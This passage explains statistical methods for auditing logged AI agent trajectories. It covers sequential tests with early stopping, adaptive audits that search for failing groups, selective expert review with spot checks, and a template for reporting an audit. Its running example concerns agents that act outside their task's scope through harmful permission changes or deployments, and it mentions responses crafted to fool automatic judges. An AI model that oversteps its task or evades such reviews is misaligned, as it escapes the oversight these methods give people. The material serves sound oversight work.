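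Suppose the auditor wants to test whether the harm rate among permission changes is at most 5%, and bets that it is 20%. The score starts at 1. Each harmful trajectory multiplies it by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each harmless one by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The auditor may reject the hypothesis as soon as the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 5% or less, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor checks it.

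Three harmful trajectories among the first nine would bring the score to 4³ × 0.84⁶, or about 23, and end the test. At the true rate of 20%, the test takes about 25 reviews on average. The auditor could then move the other 125 targeted reviews to code edits. This would raise the chance of finding the unknown episodes among code edits from 4% to about 7%, but lower the chance of finding those among permission changes from 80% to about 25%.

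Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, extend this approach to audits that search for a weak spot while they run. Their method tests two opposing hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis:** the system performs acceptably in every group that makes up at least a given share of cases.
- **The auditor's hypothesis:** after a set number of reviews, the auditor's search will have settled on a group where the system fails.

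If the evidence rejects the model's hypothesis, the system has a failing group. If it rejects the auditor's hypothesis, the system has passed the audit. Each hypothesis has a running score, and the audit stops when either score reaches 20. A failure can end the audit at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the set number of reviews is complete.

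The most successful version of their test adjusts its bets to the failure rate so far. It also spreads its stake across the different times when the auditor might have found the failing group, so that a slow start does not ruin the score.

The first test of the method used 448 science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. In some versions, the simulated system was weak at chemistry. An auditor who knew this in advance could prove it with 15–25 reviews. Auditors who learned during the audit where to look found the weakness more often than those who followed a fixed plan. Auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failing group.

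The second test used a system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The adaptive auditor had no access to the categories, yet it concentrated on the ones where the system was inaccurate.

A pass therefore applies only to the search the auditor carried out. It supports a claim about the whole system only if that search would eventually find any failing group. The experiments also looked for groups that made up at least 5% of cases. In the running example, permission changes make up 2% of the frame and the unknown episodes 0.02%, so the auditor would have to set a much lower minimum and use a search that could find groups that small.

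### Capping the share of missed errors

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to have experts review as few AI decisions as possible while ensuring that no more than a chosen share of the errors goes unreviewed. An auditor who picked decisions at random would have to review 90% of them to keep that share to 10%.

Their method requires a confidence score for every decision. The auditor reviews all decisions with scores below a threshold and a random few of the rest as spot checks. Each time a review finds an error, the threshold changes by

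η × (1 − π − α)/π

where α is the largest acceptable share of unreviewed errors, η is a step size, and π is the probability with which the auditor chose that decision for review. Below the threshold π is 1. Above it, π is the spot-check rate, γ.

With an α of 10% and a γ of 5%, an error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 17η, so the auditor reviews more. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.1η. The increase is much larger because each error found in a 5% spot check represents about 20 errors, most of which nobody reviewed.

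On average over the random draws, the share of errors that go unreviewed differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / number of errors

This holds even if the confidence scores are useless, although the auditor then has to review much more. It assumes that the expert recognizes every error.

The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With an η of 0.1 and a γ of 5%, the formula allows a deviation of about 4 percentage points for the 730 known episodes, so at most about 14% of them would go unreviewed. But the spot checks alone would take up to 5,000 reviews, ten times the company's budget. Lowering γ to 0.2% would reduce the spot checks to about 200 but raise the possible deviation to 70 points. For the 20 unknown episodes, the possible deviation exceeds 100 points even with a γ of 5%, so the formula provides no guarantee for them.

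For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant that caps unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. With a cap of 0.1% and the same 5% spot checks, at most about 130 harmful episodes in 100,000 would go unreviewed. They also describe a version for batches, but its guarantee weakens as the batches grow.

Errors were much more common in their tests. On 7,040 responses to unsafe requests, where people had judged 30% of the responses unsafe, the share of errors that escaped review stayed close to the target. On 1,361 responses that included attempts to fool automatic judges, two of the three methods slightly exceeded the target. When the researchers made errors rarer in another test, the tuned version of their most efficient method let through more errors than it should have.

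A company could afford thousands of reviews if a stronger AI model did them, but the cap would cover only errors that the model recognizes. With 500 human reviews, the company in the running example is better off with the mixed plan.

### Signs of a failing plan

The random portion lets the auditor check the assumptions behind the targeted reviews. Suppose the auditor assumed that only one code edit in 10,000 was harmful. If so, there would be a 1.4% chance of finding a harmful one among 140, so a single case is good reason to doubt the assumption. A sample with no harmful edits would not confirm it, though, because at the true rate of one in 1,000, the 140 reviews still have an 87% chance of finding nothing.

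| Warning sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Random reviews find harm in a cluster labeled safe | The label describes only typical members | Move reviews to that cluster |
| Targeted reviews find harm no more often than random ones | The clusters reflect subject matter, or the suspicion was wrong | Return to proportional sampling |
| One case makes up most of the prevalence estimate | A large cluster got too few reviews | Recheck the case, then read more of that cluster |
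| Reviewers miss known cases planted in the queue | They lack context or clear instructions | Correct this and reread a sample |
| Most of the missing transcripts come from one cluster | A logging fault, or someone removed them | Investigate before estimating anything |
| Confirmed cases change clusters when the algorithm runs again | The clusters are unstable | Rely on the random portion |

The auditor should decide on these responses before the audit starts. Any change to the plan applies only to later reviews, and the report should mention it.

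### What to put in the report

Suppose the company follows the mixed plan without changes. The random portion contains one harmful episode, a permission change. The targeted reviews find three harmful deployments and 30 harmful permission changes. The company could fill in a reporting template like this:

| Item | Entry in this audit |
|---|---|
| Goal | Estimate how often agents act outside the scope of their task; look for serious harm of any other kind |
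| Frame | 100,000 trajectories recorded up to a fixed date, including runs cut short |
| Selection | 200 random reviews, 150 targeted at deployments, 150 targeted at permission changes |
| Inclusion probabilities | Code edits and data analyses 0.2%; deployments 2.1%; permission changes 7.7% |
| Findings, random portion | 1 harmful episode in 200 |
| Findings, targeted portion | 3 in 150 deployments; 30 in 150 permission changes |
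| Estimated prevalence | 0.55%, or about 550 trajectories |
| Upper limit, known harm in code edits and data analyses | About 1,480 trajectories (95% confidence) |
| Upper limit, any other kind of harm | About 1,480 trajectories (95% confidence) |
| Reviewers | Did not know how each transcript was selected; a second person checked reported cases |
| Changes during the audit | None |
| Not examined | 99,500 unread transcripts; work that left no log; harm visible only across several trajectories |

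The company should keep the findings from the two portions separate. A reader who saw only "34 harmful episodes in 500" might conclude that 7% of trajectories are harmful.

The auditors should also report the upper limits with the estimate of 550. The standard error calculated from this sample is only 0.10 percentage points, about a third of the true value, because the two largest clusters produced no cases. The random portion alone gives an exact 95% interval from 0.01% to 2.8%, which is much wider but does not depend on the clusters.

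The limit of 1,480 on harm that nobody has described covers the worst case, in which all of that harm is in the two lightly sampled clusters. If it were all among the permission changes, the limit would be about 37. An all-random sample of 500 in which reviewers found no harm would have given a limit of about 600 wherever the harm was. All these limits assume that the reviewers would have recognized the harm.

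If the audit used a test that allows early stopping, the report should also state the hypothesis, the stopping threshold and the search strategy. Outsiders may want to check the verdicts themselves. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends anonymizing transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. The company could first share the transcripts of the 34 harmful episodes and a random selection of those its reviewers judged harmless.
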